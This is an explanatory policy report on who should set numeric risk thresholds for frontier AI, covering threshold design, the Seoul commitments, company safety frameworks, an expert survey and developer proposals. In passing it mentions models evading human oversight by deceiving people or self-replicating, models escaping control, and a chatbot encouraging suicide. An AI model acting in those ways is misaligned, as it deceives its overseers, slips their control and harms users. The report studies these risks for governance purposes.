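# Proposals for Governments to Set Numeric Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI

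## What is a numeric risk threshold for AI?

A numeric risk threshold for AI is a limit, written as a probability and an amount of harm, above which the risk from an AI system counts as too high. Regulators in other industries have set such limits for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, caps the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, offer a template for AI in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Under this template, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. The paper does not give values for X and Y. Most of the dispute about AI risk thresholds is over who should set those values, and whether anyone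 could tell if a company had kept to them.

The proposals cover frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models or systems at or near the most capable that exist at a given time. In mid-2024, Koessler and colleagues gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples, but newer models have long since surpassed all three.

In this literature, risk means the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. It covers harm to people and society, such as deaths, injuries and economic damage, but not dangers to the company, such as lawsuits. The definition also excludes benefits, which are considered when deciding how much risk to accept. A threshold can also apply to an event that might lead to harm, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues note that the probability of such an event is usually easier to estimate than the number of deaths, but that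 it is harder to decide what probability to allow.

### Compute, capability and risk

AI policy uses three kinds of threshold, and they differ in what they measure and in what happens when a model crosses one. Koessler and colleagues assign them these jobs:

| Threshold | What it measures | What crossing it should trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The amount of computation that went into training the model | Closer scrutiny and some precautionary measures, such as better security |
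| Capability threshold | What the model can do | Specific extra safeguards, or a pause until they are in place |
| Risk threshold | The estimated likelihood and severity of harm | Ideally, the decision on whether more safety measures are necessary; for now, one input to it |

Computation is useful for setting thresholds because a developer can count it and can forecast it before training starts. The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train as posing systemic risk, and requires their providers to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. A 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and mostly required companies to notify the government and report on their testing and security. But computation is only a proxy for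 capability (bigger training runs have tended to produce more capable models), and capability is only a proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore want to use compute thresholds as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, but not to decide whether a company may release a model.

A capability threshold is more closely related to harm. Developers test, for instance, how much a model helps with making a pathogen or breaking into a computer network, and they add safeguards if the result passes a point they set beforehand. Such tests are imperfect, but their results are much less uncertain than any estimate of risk. However, they do not measure factors outside the model. The danger posed by a model's skill in virology also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are, whether they can get access, and how well society has prepared.

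A risk threshold takes all of that into account because it refers to the harm itself. It also gives different dangers a common unit. A company that sets capability thresholds for biology and hacking without estimating the risk behind either may unknowingly tolerate far more danger in one field than in the other. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide, once a model is ready for release, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But someone has to estimate the risk, and because there is little data on past accidents involving frontier AI, the estimate has to come mostly from modelling and expert judgement.

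Terminology varies between sources. Some, including the US standards agency NIST, use "risk tolerance" for what others call a risk threshold. The 2023 version of OpenAI's safety policy used "risk thresholds" for limits defined by model capabilities, but Koessler and colleagues classify those limits as capability thresholds.

### Turning "risk must be low" into a threshold

If a rule said only that "the risk from this model must be low", neither a company nor a regulator could prove whether the company had complied. The rule needs several more parts to become a threshold. Any figures used to illustrate those parts are placeholders, because how a government might arrive at real ones is a large, separate subject.

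Setting a threshold starts with choosing the type of harm it covers. Deaths, injuries and economic damage may each need a limit, and so may deaths from different causes, such as biological attacks. The narrower the type of harm, the stricter its limit has to be, because it accounts for only part of the total risk. US rocket-launch rules once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast), and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, about the same total.

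The next part of a threshold is severity. Regulators commonly distinguish individual risk, the yearly probability that an activity kills a given person, from societal risk, the yearly probability that a single event kills at least a given number of people. Societal risk is the natural measure for an AI catastrophe, so the example can use "1,000 people or more in one attack". A regulator could instead set a series of limits, with a lower probability for each larger death toll, and plot them as a line on an F-N curve, a graph of the yearly frequency F of events that kill N or more people.

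"Low" then needs a number and a period, such as 1 in 100,000 per year. The same number per day would add up to roughly 1 in 270 over a year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit AI because it matches the business cycle, but they note that developing a biological weapon can take several years. A limit that applied only to the twelve months after release would not cover an attack that took longer to develop. One way around this is to apply the yearly limit to every later year as well.

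The territory a threshold should cover is easier to decide. The US nuclear regulator considers people within one mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for societal risk. Frontier AI companies serve customers all over the world, and harm can occur anywhere, so the threshold should count deaths worldwide.

A threshold must also specify which deaths count against the model. People can carry out biological attacks without AI, so a limit on the total probability would hold developers to account for attacks in which their models played no part. The usual solution is to limit marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline. Koessler and colleagues favor measuring this increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They are less sure about the baseline, which could be a world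 without current AI systems, one that includes competitors' systems, or one that also includes the company's own earlier models. The choice can determine whether a model meets the threshold. If every company measures itself against what it expects its rivals to release, each can justify behaving recklessly on the ground that the others will. If the baseline rises with each new model, total risk can grow through small increases that each stay below the limit. The example will use the strict baseline, a world in which attackers have no frontier AI.

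Governments also have to specify whether the limit applies to risk before or after the developer adds safeguards. Risk after safeguards is the more useful measure here, because it is the risk society is left with.

Koessler and colleagues do not settle whether a threshold should apply to one model, one company, or all frontier AI in the world. Suppose 16 companies each have five models in use, and each model carries a risk of exactly 1 in 100,000 per year. If the risks add up, the worldwide risk is 80 in 100,000, or 1 in 1,250 per year. The total could be lower if the risks overlap, as they may, since an attacker needs only one model. If 1 in 100,000 were instead the worldwide limit, divided equally, each of the 80 models could carry a risk of only 1 in 8 million per year. A threshold with no stated unit could mean either limit, and the two differ by a factor of 80.

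With a limit per model, the finished threshold reads:

> In any year after its release, no single frontier AI model with its developer's safeguards in place may add more than 1 in 100,000 to that year's probability of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people anywhere in the world. The increase is measured against a world in which attackers have no frontier AI.

This wording is clumsy and leaves legal gaps, the largest of which is probably how to handle uncertainty. If experts put the added risk somewhere between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000, the company would meet the threshold at the low estimate but exceed it at the high one, so a rule would have to state which estimate counts. Koessler and colleagues treat this as a value judgement about whether to err towards false alarms or missed dangers, and they favour a larger margin of safety where the harm is more severe and harder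 to reverse.

### Two ways to use the number

Most industries use risk thresholds directly to make go/no-go decisions. For a frontier AI company, the decision would be whether to start a large training run or release a model. The company estimates the risk and compares it with the threshold. In the biological example, if the estimate is 4 in 100,000, the company adds safeguards, such as closer monitoring of users or restricted access to the model's biological skills, and goes ahead once a new estimate is below 1 in 100,000. Instead of ruling out the activity, exceeding the threshold could require the company to notify its board, get a regulator's permission, or pay for more outside testing. Many industries use two thresholds. Risks above the upper one are banned, and risks between the two must be made "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing them until further reductions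 would cost grossly more than they gain.

To use a risk threshold indirectly, a company or regulator first works out which capabilities would push the risk over the threshold and makes those its capability thresholds. From then on, it tests models for those capabilities. A risk model connects the two kinds of threshold by breaking the path from a model's capabilities to a harm into steps that people can assign probabilities to.

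As a simplified case, suppose ten groups a year attempt a biological attack on the scale of the example. When the probabilities are small, the yearly risk is roughly the number of groups times each group's chance of success. To keep the added risk under 1 in 100,000, the AI model must not raise a group's chance by more than 1 in a million on average. The capability threshold is the level of biological skill that would give that much help. Now suppose the developer has safeguards that stop nine groups in ten from getting the help. Only one group a year would then get it, so the model could be ten times as helpful without exceeding the risk threshold. The risk threshold can therefore be used to set both a capability threshold and a standard for how good the safeguards must be once a model passes it.

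The toy example assumes ten groups, but estimating that number is the hard part. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence on how many malicious actors there are and where society is vulnerable. They find a precedent for using risk thresholds indirectly in the US nuclear industry, where the regulator consults its safety goals when judging whether plants need new general requirements.

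The paper recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. It also allows companies to use risk thresholds directly, as a check in case a capability threshold is in the wrong place. In both uses, the risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, at least until risk estimates become more reliable. The paper also observes that companies setting capability thresholds tended to consider whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, but not how likely that harm was. Thresholds set this way can be too strict, because other things may stop the harm from happening.

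### Seoul, May 2024

In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* proposed, among other practices, that companies specify risk thresholds in advance and commit to mitigations at each. The AI Seoul Summit, which the UK and South Korea hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024 as the successor to a first summit at Bletchley Park, went further and produced promises.

In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union accepted a role in identifying the thresholds at which the risks from frontier AI would be severe without appropriate mitigations. They planned to do this with companies, academics and civil society, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They singled out the dangers of models that give non-state actors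 meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and of models that evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or replicating themselves without permission.

The ministers promised somewhat less than a risk threshold. A company can use the point at which risk becomes severe *without* mitigations to decide when it needs safeguards, but not how much risk may remain once those safeguards are working. The finished sentence about biological attacks does set that limit. The ministers also wrote mainly about capabilities, which they said they would help to define, and they mentioned no probability.

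Companies made the other promise a day earlier. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, 16 companies agreed to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also agreed to explain how they chose the thresholds, take input from their home governments "as appropriate", and publish the result in a safety framework, a policy on which thresholds a developer tests for and what it does on reaching one. If no mitigation could keep the risks below the thresholds, they would not develop or deploy the model. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, although China's government did not join the ministers' statement.

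These commitments are voluntary. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them in the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Companies could base their thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or something else, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had breached them.

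### What the companies' safety frameworks use

Given that freedom, companies have mostly used capability thresholds, as OpenAI does in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels: High, for capabilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical, for capabilities that could open up unprecedented new ones. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI meant that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI applied stronger safeguards as a result. The threshold concerns what the model can do, not how probable or how large a damaging attack would be.

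OpenAI makes go/no-go decisions on safety grounds. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), it wrote that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet OpenAI's own safety standards. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, and it has begun to use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use.

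It is hard to hold companies to other frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve developers’ frameworks and finds the commitments so vague that an outsider struggles to predict what a company will decide, or to tell afterwards whether it did what it promised. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54%, three times the median score.

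The newest industry proposal also bases its thresholds on capabilities. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want common standards that require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They prefer to measure capability using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

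## Who should choose the number: governments or companies?

So far, prominent developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have largely defined the thresholds for the most dangerous AI risks themselves (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*). Most of these are capability thresholds. By June 2025, Newman, Raman and colleagues judged that models had started to approach them and that people would have to learn to say no to some releases. Saying no costs the developer money, which is one reason many researchers want somebody else to set the limit.

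Even supporters of the company frameworks want governments involved. The early frameworks were called responsible scaling policies. METR, a nonprofit that had consulted with several parties on these policies, predicted in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that wide adoption of good ones would significantly reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe compared with business as usual. But METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and described the policies as a first step that concerned developers could take by themselves. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, by another advocate, argues that voluntary policies cannot replace regulation because companies are unlikely to adopt them universally.

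The current dispute is over who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Under almost any proposal, companies would still do most of the risk estimation.

### People outside the company bear the harm

If someone used an AI model to help carry out a biological attack that killed a thousand people, most of the victims would have no contract with the company that built it and no vote on its board, and some would never have used its product. The company receives the revenue from the model, but people outside the company bear part of the risk. By this argument, an institution accountable to those people should choose the number, and a government is the obvious candidate.

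In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan, researchers at the think tank International Center for Future Generations, regard the acceptable level of risk as a judgement about trade-offs, not a calculation. Only a complete ban would cut the risk from advanced AI to zero, and it would also deprive society of all the technology's benefits. Somebody has to decide how much danger is worth how much benefit. Skill in machine learning gives nobody special authority over that decision, which weakens the argument that companies should set the threshold because they understand the risk best.

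Companies make this decision differently when each decides on its own. Behrens and Özcan compared the commitments Anthropic and OpenAI had made, as of October 2024, for a model that could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic committed to halt development and deployment unless the required safeguards were in place. OpenAI committed to withhold deployment but could keep developing the model, which attackers might then steal. The people exposed to the danger had no say in either policy.

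The argument for governments is weaker for people outside the developer's home country. AI can cause deaths anywhere, but a US regulator answers to US voters, and someone in Nairobi has hardly more influence over the US government than over a company in San Francisco. For people like them, the argument supports an international agreement more than a decision by any one government. Behrens and Özcan want the consensus to be international if possible, and they want decision makers to reach it together with groups that represent the people affected.

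Having a government choose the number does not by itself give the public a say. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* warns that AI risk management, on its current path, will favour technocratic practices that suit the workflows of large technology companies and the mostly technical experts they employ, without reducing harm enough. A regulator that took its risk models and staff from the industry could easily choose the same number the industry would. Proposals for public deliberation are partly an attempt to prevent this.

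### Companies have a motive to find their own risk acceptable

A company that finds its model too risky has to delay or abandon something it has spent heavily to build, so it has a motive to choose a lenient limit and to produce a low estimate of the risk. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds averaged 1.54, the second-highest score. The statement that companies may downplay risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a risk threshold averaged 1.44.

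A month after METR's post, Simeon Campos, the founder of the nonprofit SaferAI, criticized the company policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023). He argued that they lacked core components of basic risk management, painted a rosy and misleading picture of the dangers, and allowed companies to oversell and underdeliver. He compared them with a general risk management standard, which he cites as ISO/IEC 31000, and listed where they fell short. He also objected to the name and suggested "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead. Campos believed that the third safety level in Anthropic's policy could not rule out a 1% risk of human extinction, and he wrote that "catastrophic scaling" might be a more apt name for such a policy than "responsible scaling".

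The 1% is Campos's own judgement, so it is weak evidence of how large the risk is. His complaint about overselling holds up better. A company can call its policy responsible with little risk of being contradicted if the policy gives no probability of harm, and Behrens and Özcan found no such figure in any of the frameworks they reviewed a year later. But this supports having a number more than it supports having a government choose it. A government policy with the same structure as the company policies would have the same defects.

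Past cases provide some evidence about the motive. Behrens and Özcan write that before the 2008 financial crisis, US regulators largely trusted financial institutions to assess and manage their own risks, and the institutions took on more and more risk. They also cite Boeing, which kept critical information about the risks of an automated flight control feature on the 737 MAX from regulators and pilots. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed more than 300 people. In a milder case from AI, an outside group that was supposed to test OpenAI's o1 model for misalignment did not have enough time to finish.

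In the Boeing case, however, the US government already set the safety limits for aircraft. That did not help, because the regulator depended on the company for its information. If a government sets the risk threshold for AI but companies still supply the evidence, their conflict of interest will affect the risk estimates instead of the threshold. The government therefore has to pair the threshold with independent checks.

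Companies also have some reasons to be strict. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), a reputation for safety can attract customers, business partners and talented staff, and can reduce the damage after an incident. But OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own standards, which it is free to rewrite.

### Separate limits can loosen together

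The GovAI brief shows that companies setting their own limits can be influenced by what their competitors do. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk their models add compared with competitors' models. Under this approach, a company could weaken its safeguards because a rival had released a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

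OpenAI's version had the most conditions. The company could adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirmed that another developer had released a model of High or Critical capability without comparable protections. It also had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's version of May 2025 let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little risk.

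These provisions had become broader and more common over time. Under its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic would consider loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. It adopted the broader wording in October 2024. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such provision in their first frameworks, but each added one in 2025.

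Meta's wording is the strangest. Under its framework of February 2025, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. On a literal reading, if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither model would qualify, because each attacker could have used the other one. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test, and they describe an analogous problem in liability law. If a worker spends time in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to make him fatally ill, each mine owner can truthfully say that he would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all the owners liable.

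The logic behind these provisions is not silly. If a terrorist can already get dangerous help from one model, strict safeguards on another may achieve little. But Williams and colleagues argue that total risk stays the same only under conditions that often fail:

- **Attackers must know about the weaker model.** They may instead use the most famous one, so loosening that one helps them.
- **They must be able to switch easily.** An open model that they have to run themselves may take more skill or computing power than a commercial service.
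- **Two models together must be no more useful than one.** Models with different strengths can complement each other in an attack.

The reasoning fails more clearly for accidents, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's suicide, because the harm grows with the number of people exposed. It holds up even worse for loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second model like it roughly doubles the chance that at least one escapes, and several escaped models might help each other.

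Even if companies made all these comparisons perfectly, standards could still fall. They could fall suddenly, if other companies followed a careless one to avoid losing business, or gradually, as the baseline rises. If each company allows its new model to be 10% riskier than the riskiest one already on the market, the riskiest model after eight releases is more than twice as risky as the original. Williams and colleagues consider both patterns plausible, especially without a regulator or another body that monitors total risk. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

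No company can control the overall risk alone, because it controls only its own models. Anthropic acknowledged this in the same provision that let it lower its safeguards, where it promised to press the US government to bring the overall risk down to an acceptable level. An industry agreement might help a little. The Frontier Model Forum, a body of leading AI companies, has warned of "risk creep" and suggested common practices. But a voluntary agreement breaks down once one company leaves it.

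The claim that only a state can cap the total needs two qualifications. First, a state may choose not to count the total. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies judge their security measures against openly available models, according to Williams and colleagues, and it is unclear whether they may do the same for safety measures. An official rule can therefore contain the same loophole. Second, no single state governs all thirteen organisations with frameworks, which included Shanghai AI Lab, South Korea's Naver and the Emirati company G42. A government could relax its own limit because foreign developers face a weaker one, using the same reasoning as the companies.

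### What other dangerous industries do

Behrens and Özcan studied who sets the acceptable level of risk in nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. They chose these sectors because they can harm the public and already have well-developed systems for assessing risk. Accidents in two of them also easily cross borders. They found that in all four, governments and international agencies define the acceptable level of risk and how to measure it. Companies then have to prove, using methods the authorities set, that their products meet it. Companies of the same type in the same country follow the same rules, and inspectors keep checking after a product goes on sale or a plant starts up.

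They found that AI companies defined both the acceptable risk and the way to measure it, while government institutes tested models only if a company volunteered access. They call this the reverse of the practice elsewhere.

This is probably the best evidence that governments can do the job, but it is weaker than it might seem. Behrens and Özcan selected sectors with mature risk systems, so they were likely to find regulators in charge, and their sample could not show whether some industry had managed well without them. A government can also have the final say without publishing a number. The UK's nuclear regulator relies mainly on the ALARP principle and judges each plant individually, and Japan's medicines regulator weighs each drug's benefits against its risks. Numeric limits matter in most of the systems Behrens and Özcan examined, but usually alongside other tools.

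In several other industries, the rules came after a disaster. The United States introduced safety guidelines for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major failures, and the thalidomide scandal strongly influenced modern drug regulation. Behrens and Özcan conclude that governments should act on AI before an accident forces them to. That seems right, but a regulator that acts early has no accident record to help it choose a number.

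### The case for companies

Companies know their own models and customers best, and Schuett and colleagues note that companies also employ many safety researchers and have more resources than other research institutions. Governments start with less expertise, and a regulator that does not understand the technology could set a limit that no developer can meet or that every developer meets without effort.

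But this is mostly an argument about who should estimate the risk. Aircraft makers know their aircraft better than the aviation authority does, but the authority still sets the limit. Estimating the risk and setting the limit do overlap, since nobody can choose a sensible limit without some idea of what safeguards cost and how well they work, and companies know most about that. Governments therefore have a strong reason to consult companies, but not obviously a reason to let them decide.

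Developers' knowledge also has limits. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its third-level protections before it had determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. According to Williams and colleagues, the company explained that evaluating capabilities is inherently difficult and takes longer as models approach higher thresholds. The decision was cautious and reasonable, but it shows that a developer can be unsure even of its own model's abilities, which are much easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe.

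Another objection is that government thresholds could give officials too much power. A threshold can be enforced only if somebody can stop a company that exceeds it, and in nuclear energy, medicines and aviation, regulators usually do this by withholding or revoking a licence. Licensing frontier AI in the same way would let officials decide who may build one of the most powerful technologies in the world. They could use this authority to favour friendly companies or to punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety.

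Governments also have a conflict of interest, though a different one from companies', because they want AI for their own purposes. In a 2026 conversation, Yascha Mounk and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, discussed a clash between Anthropic and the US Department of War over restrictions on how AI may be used. They also discussed why mass domestic surveillance makes AI so difficult to govern. A government that needs a model for its armed forces or police has a motive to find the risk acceptable and to pressure a developer whose restrictions get in the way.

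Leaving the choice to companies also concentrates power, in a handful of firms that nobody elected. One published limit for every developer leaves officials less room for favouritism than a licence granted on their general impression of a company. That advantage disappears if nobody can measure the risk well, which makes Ball and Mounk's discussion of how to regulate under radical uncertainty relevant here. When honest estimates for one model differ widely, the official who chooses the estimate in effect decides whether the company meets the limit.

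### What 166 experts thought

The best available data on expert opinion come from the survey by Schuett and colleagues, a joint project of the OECD, GovAI and researchers at Oxford. They invited 379 people in autumn 2024, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 were AI researchers from outside it. The 166 who took part came in roughly similar numbers from academia, the public sector, companies and civil society. All questions were optional, and between 126 and 128 people rated each of the five options for who should set thresholds:

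| Who should set thresholds | Mean agreement (-2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | -1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | -1.03 |
| Governments alone | -0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | -0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academia, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |

Respondents gave "companies alone" the lowest score of all 98 statements and "companies now, governments later" the second lowest, though the latter is close to what most governments have allowed in practice. They objected much less to governments alone and were, on average, indifferent to joint setting. The questionnaire's example of joint setting was governments fixing outer bounds and companies setting individual thresholds within them.

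The popularity of panels is hard to interpret because a panel can agree on a limit, but somebody with legal authority has to adopt it, and the statement did not specify who. Respondents agreed strongly that governments should be able to enforce thresholds (1.46). Many of them may have wanted a regulator that consults widely and then decides, as regulators often do, but none of the five options clearly described that. When asked who should give input, respondents rated academic institutions highest (1.43), ahead of civil society (1.28), intergovernmental organisations (1.19), AI companies (1.12) and the people most affected (1.04). The general public scored only 0.66, and some participants doubted that people without technical knowledge could contribute much.

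The question behind the table covered every type of threshold, including compute and capability thresholds, so the table doesn't measure support for numeric risk thresholds alone. Respondents supported having a level above which risk is unacceptable (an average score of 1.25) but were lukewarm about making thresholds quantitative (0.62). Nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed with making them quantitative, the largest neutral share for any statement. Respondents were evenly split (0.00) on whether unreliable risk estimates rule out a strict rule against releasing a model that exceeds a risk threshold. Those from companies leaned slightly against basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (-0.08), while everyone else tended to accept it (0.70).

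The OECD also ran a public consultation from 26 July to 1 October 2024, with six open questions. It drew 45 participants, three of whom also appear among the survey's named respondents. When discussing how to set thresholds, twelve stressed expert assessment and eight stressed public consultation, partly to keep the industry from capturing the process. Thirteen discussed risk thresholds, and one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

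Schuett and colleagues describe their findings as suggestive rather than authoritative, with good reason. They chose whom to invite, fewer than half of those invited took part, and nearly half of the respondents who gave a location were in the United States or the United Kingdom. Participants may have understood key terms differently. The survey never asked whether thresholds are a good tool at all, which may have led participants to assume that they are. Its lead author had co-written GovAI's proposal for risk thresholds, although researchers outside the project reviewed the statements for bias.

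The answers are also two years old. In late October 2024, Behrens and Özcan found only five companies with a safety framework or a similar statement. A year later, Williams and colleagues counted thirteen such organisations. The respondents were judging company-set thresholds before most of these companies had published any.

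## What have AI developers asked governments to decide?

Developers have asked governments to test models, enforce companies' published policies, block dangerous releases and help slow the whole industry. They have rarely asked a government to choose how much risk is acceptable, and none of their main statements from 2023 to December 2026 appears to name a probability of harm that would be too high. The closest they have come is a severity limit of 50 people killed or injured, or $1 billion in damage, in a bill Anthropic drafted in October 2026.

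### Early requests: common standards and outside tests

Since 2023, OpenAI has called for an international authority similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. According to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, this authority could limit the "rate of growth in AI capability". Such a limit would slow how fast models improve without capping how dangerous they may become.

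*Lab Statements on AI Governance*, by Wei, Moulange and colleagues, compiles public statements by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, mostly from 2023. All three supported regulation based on the level of risk, and independent evaluation of models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported licensing or registering developers. The paper's table lists Anthropic as supporting "risk thresholds" alongside "risk responsive evaluations", so Anthropic probably meant heavier testing for more dangerous models, not a cap on the probability of harm. Wei and colleagues spent only nine person-hours on the search and warned that a longer one might find more.

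Some companies also used their safety frameworks to call for common standards. Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they lose much of their value if only one company applies them. Companies that write this want their competitors to follow the same rules, which an industry agreement could achieve without a government decision.

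The industry's clearest statement on risk thresholds is the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from 7 February 2025. The Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, accepted that risk thresholds have the most direct link to effects on society. It considered them hard to use for now because frontier AI has little accident history, may fail in unprecedented ways, and interacts with society in ways that are difficult to model. Aviation regulators, by comparison, have data and deal with well-understood failures. The Forum recommended capability thresholds as a compromise, and left open the use of risk thresholds "if and when robust estimation methods are available".

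The Frontier Model Forum also wrote that setting risk thresholds would involve difficult trade-offs between values and should follow a "multilateral discussion", by which it meant one among stakeholders from across the AI lifecycle, not necessarily among states. In a later report on its members' practices, it wrote that companies can be open about their thresholds, but that the final decision on acceptable trade-offs between risks and benefits needs inclusive public discussion and governance structures that represent collective values. The Forum did not name a body that should make this decision, and its members continued to choose their own limits.

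Anthropic made a narrower request around the time of the Paris AI summit, also in February 2025. It asked governments to make sure companies are transparent about their safety plans and to support efforts to measure dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Each company would decide what level of danger is too high, and the government would make sure it published that decision.

### June 2026: the power to block a model

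By June 2026 Anthropic wanted more than transparency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed regulating frontier AI as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft, with mandatory tests and government power to block models that present "unacceptable risks". He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear, so legislation might have missed the important ones. He thought this had changed, and his main example was Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a strong ability to find security flaws.

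Amodei proposed an authority to block like the FAA's, but without an equivalent of the FAA's numeric limit. The FAA can ground an aircraft, and it also publishes its one-in-a-billion limit, so a manufacturer knows what it has to show.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the rules would currently cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. They would address biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three risks.

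Anthropic describes roughly this sequence:

1. The developer tests its models and publishes a risk report at least every six months, including an assessment of the risk that remains after its safeguards.
2. An independent evaluator, with access to the unredacted report and the most capable models, publishes a review and states whether it disagrees about the level of risk.
3. A government agency checks whether the company did all this properly, and whether the developer or the evaluator found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite the safeguards.
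4. If it finds a violation, the agency can seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

Anthropic proposes several options for the blocking power, which lawmakers can combine. Under one option, the agency could not act on its own assessment of risk. It could respond only to missing or inadequate reports and evaluations, or to a finding by the developer or the evaluator. Anthropic intends this to prevent officials from abusing their power, which is a serious concern, but it would also prevent the government from choosing the acceptable level of risk.

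If an evaluator estimated that a model adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people, Anthropic's framework would give no way to tell whether that is "significant". Two evaluators could agree on the estimate and still disagree on whether the government may block the model, which would give a developer a reason to hire the more lenient one. Anthropic anticipates this problem, which it calls evaluator shopping, and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random. That would reduce the bias, but evaluators would still have to decide for themselves what "significant" means.

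Under the framework, a government agency could also eventually evaluate the models, threats and safeguards itself. If lawmakers chose that version, officials would judge how much risk is too much, though still without a published figure.

### Plans from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

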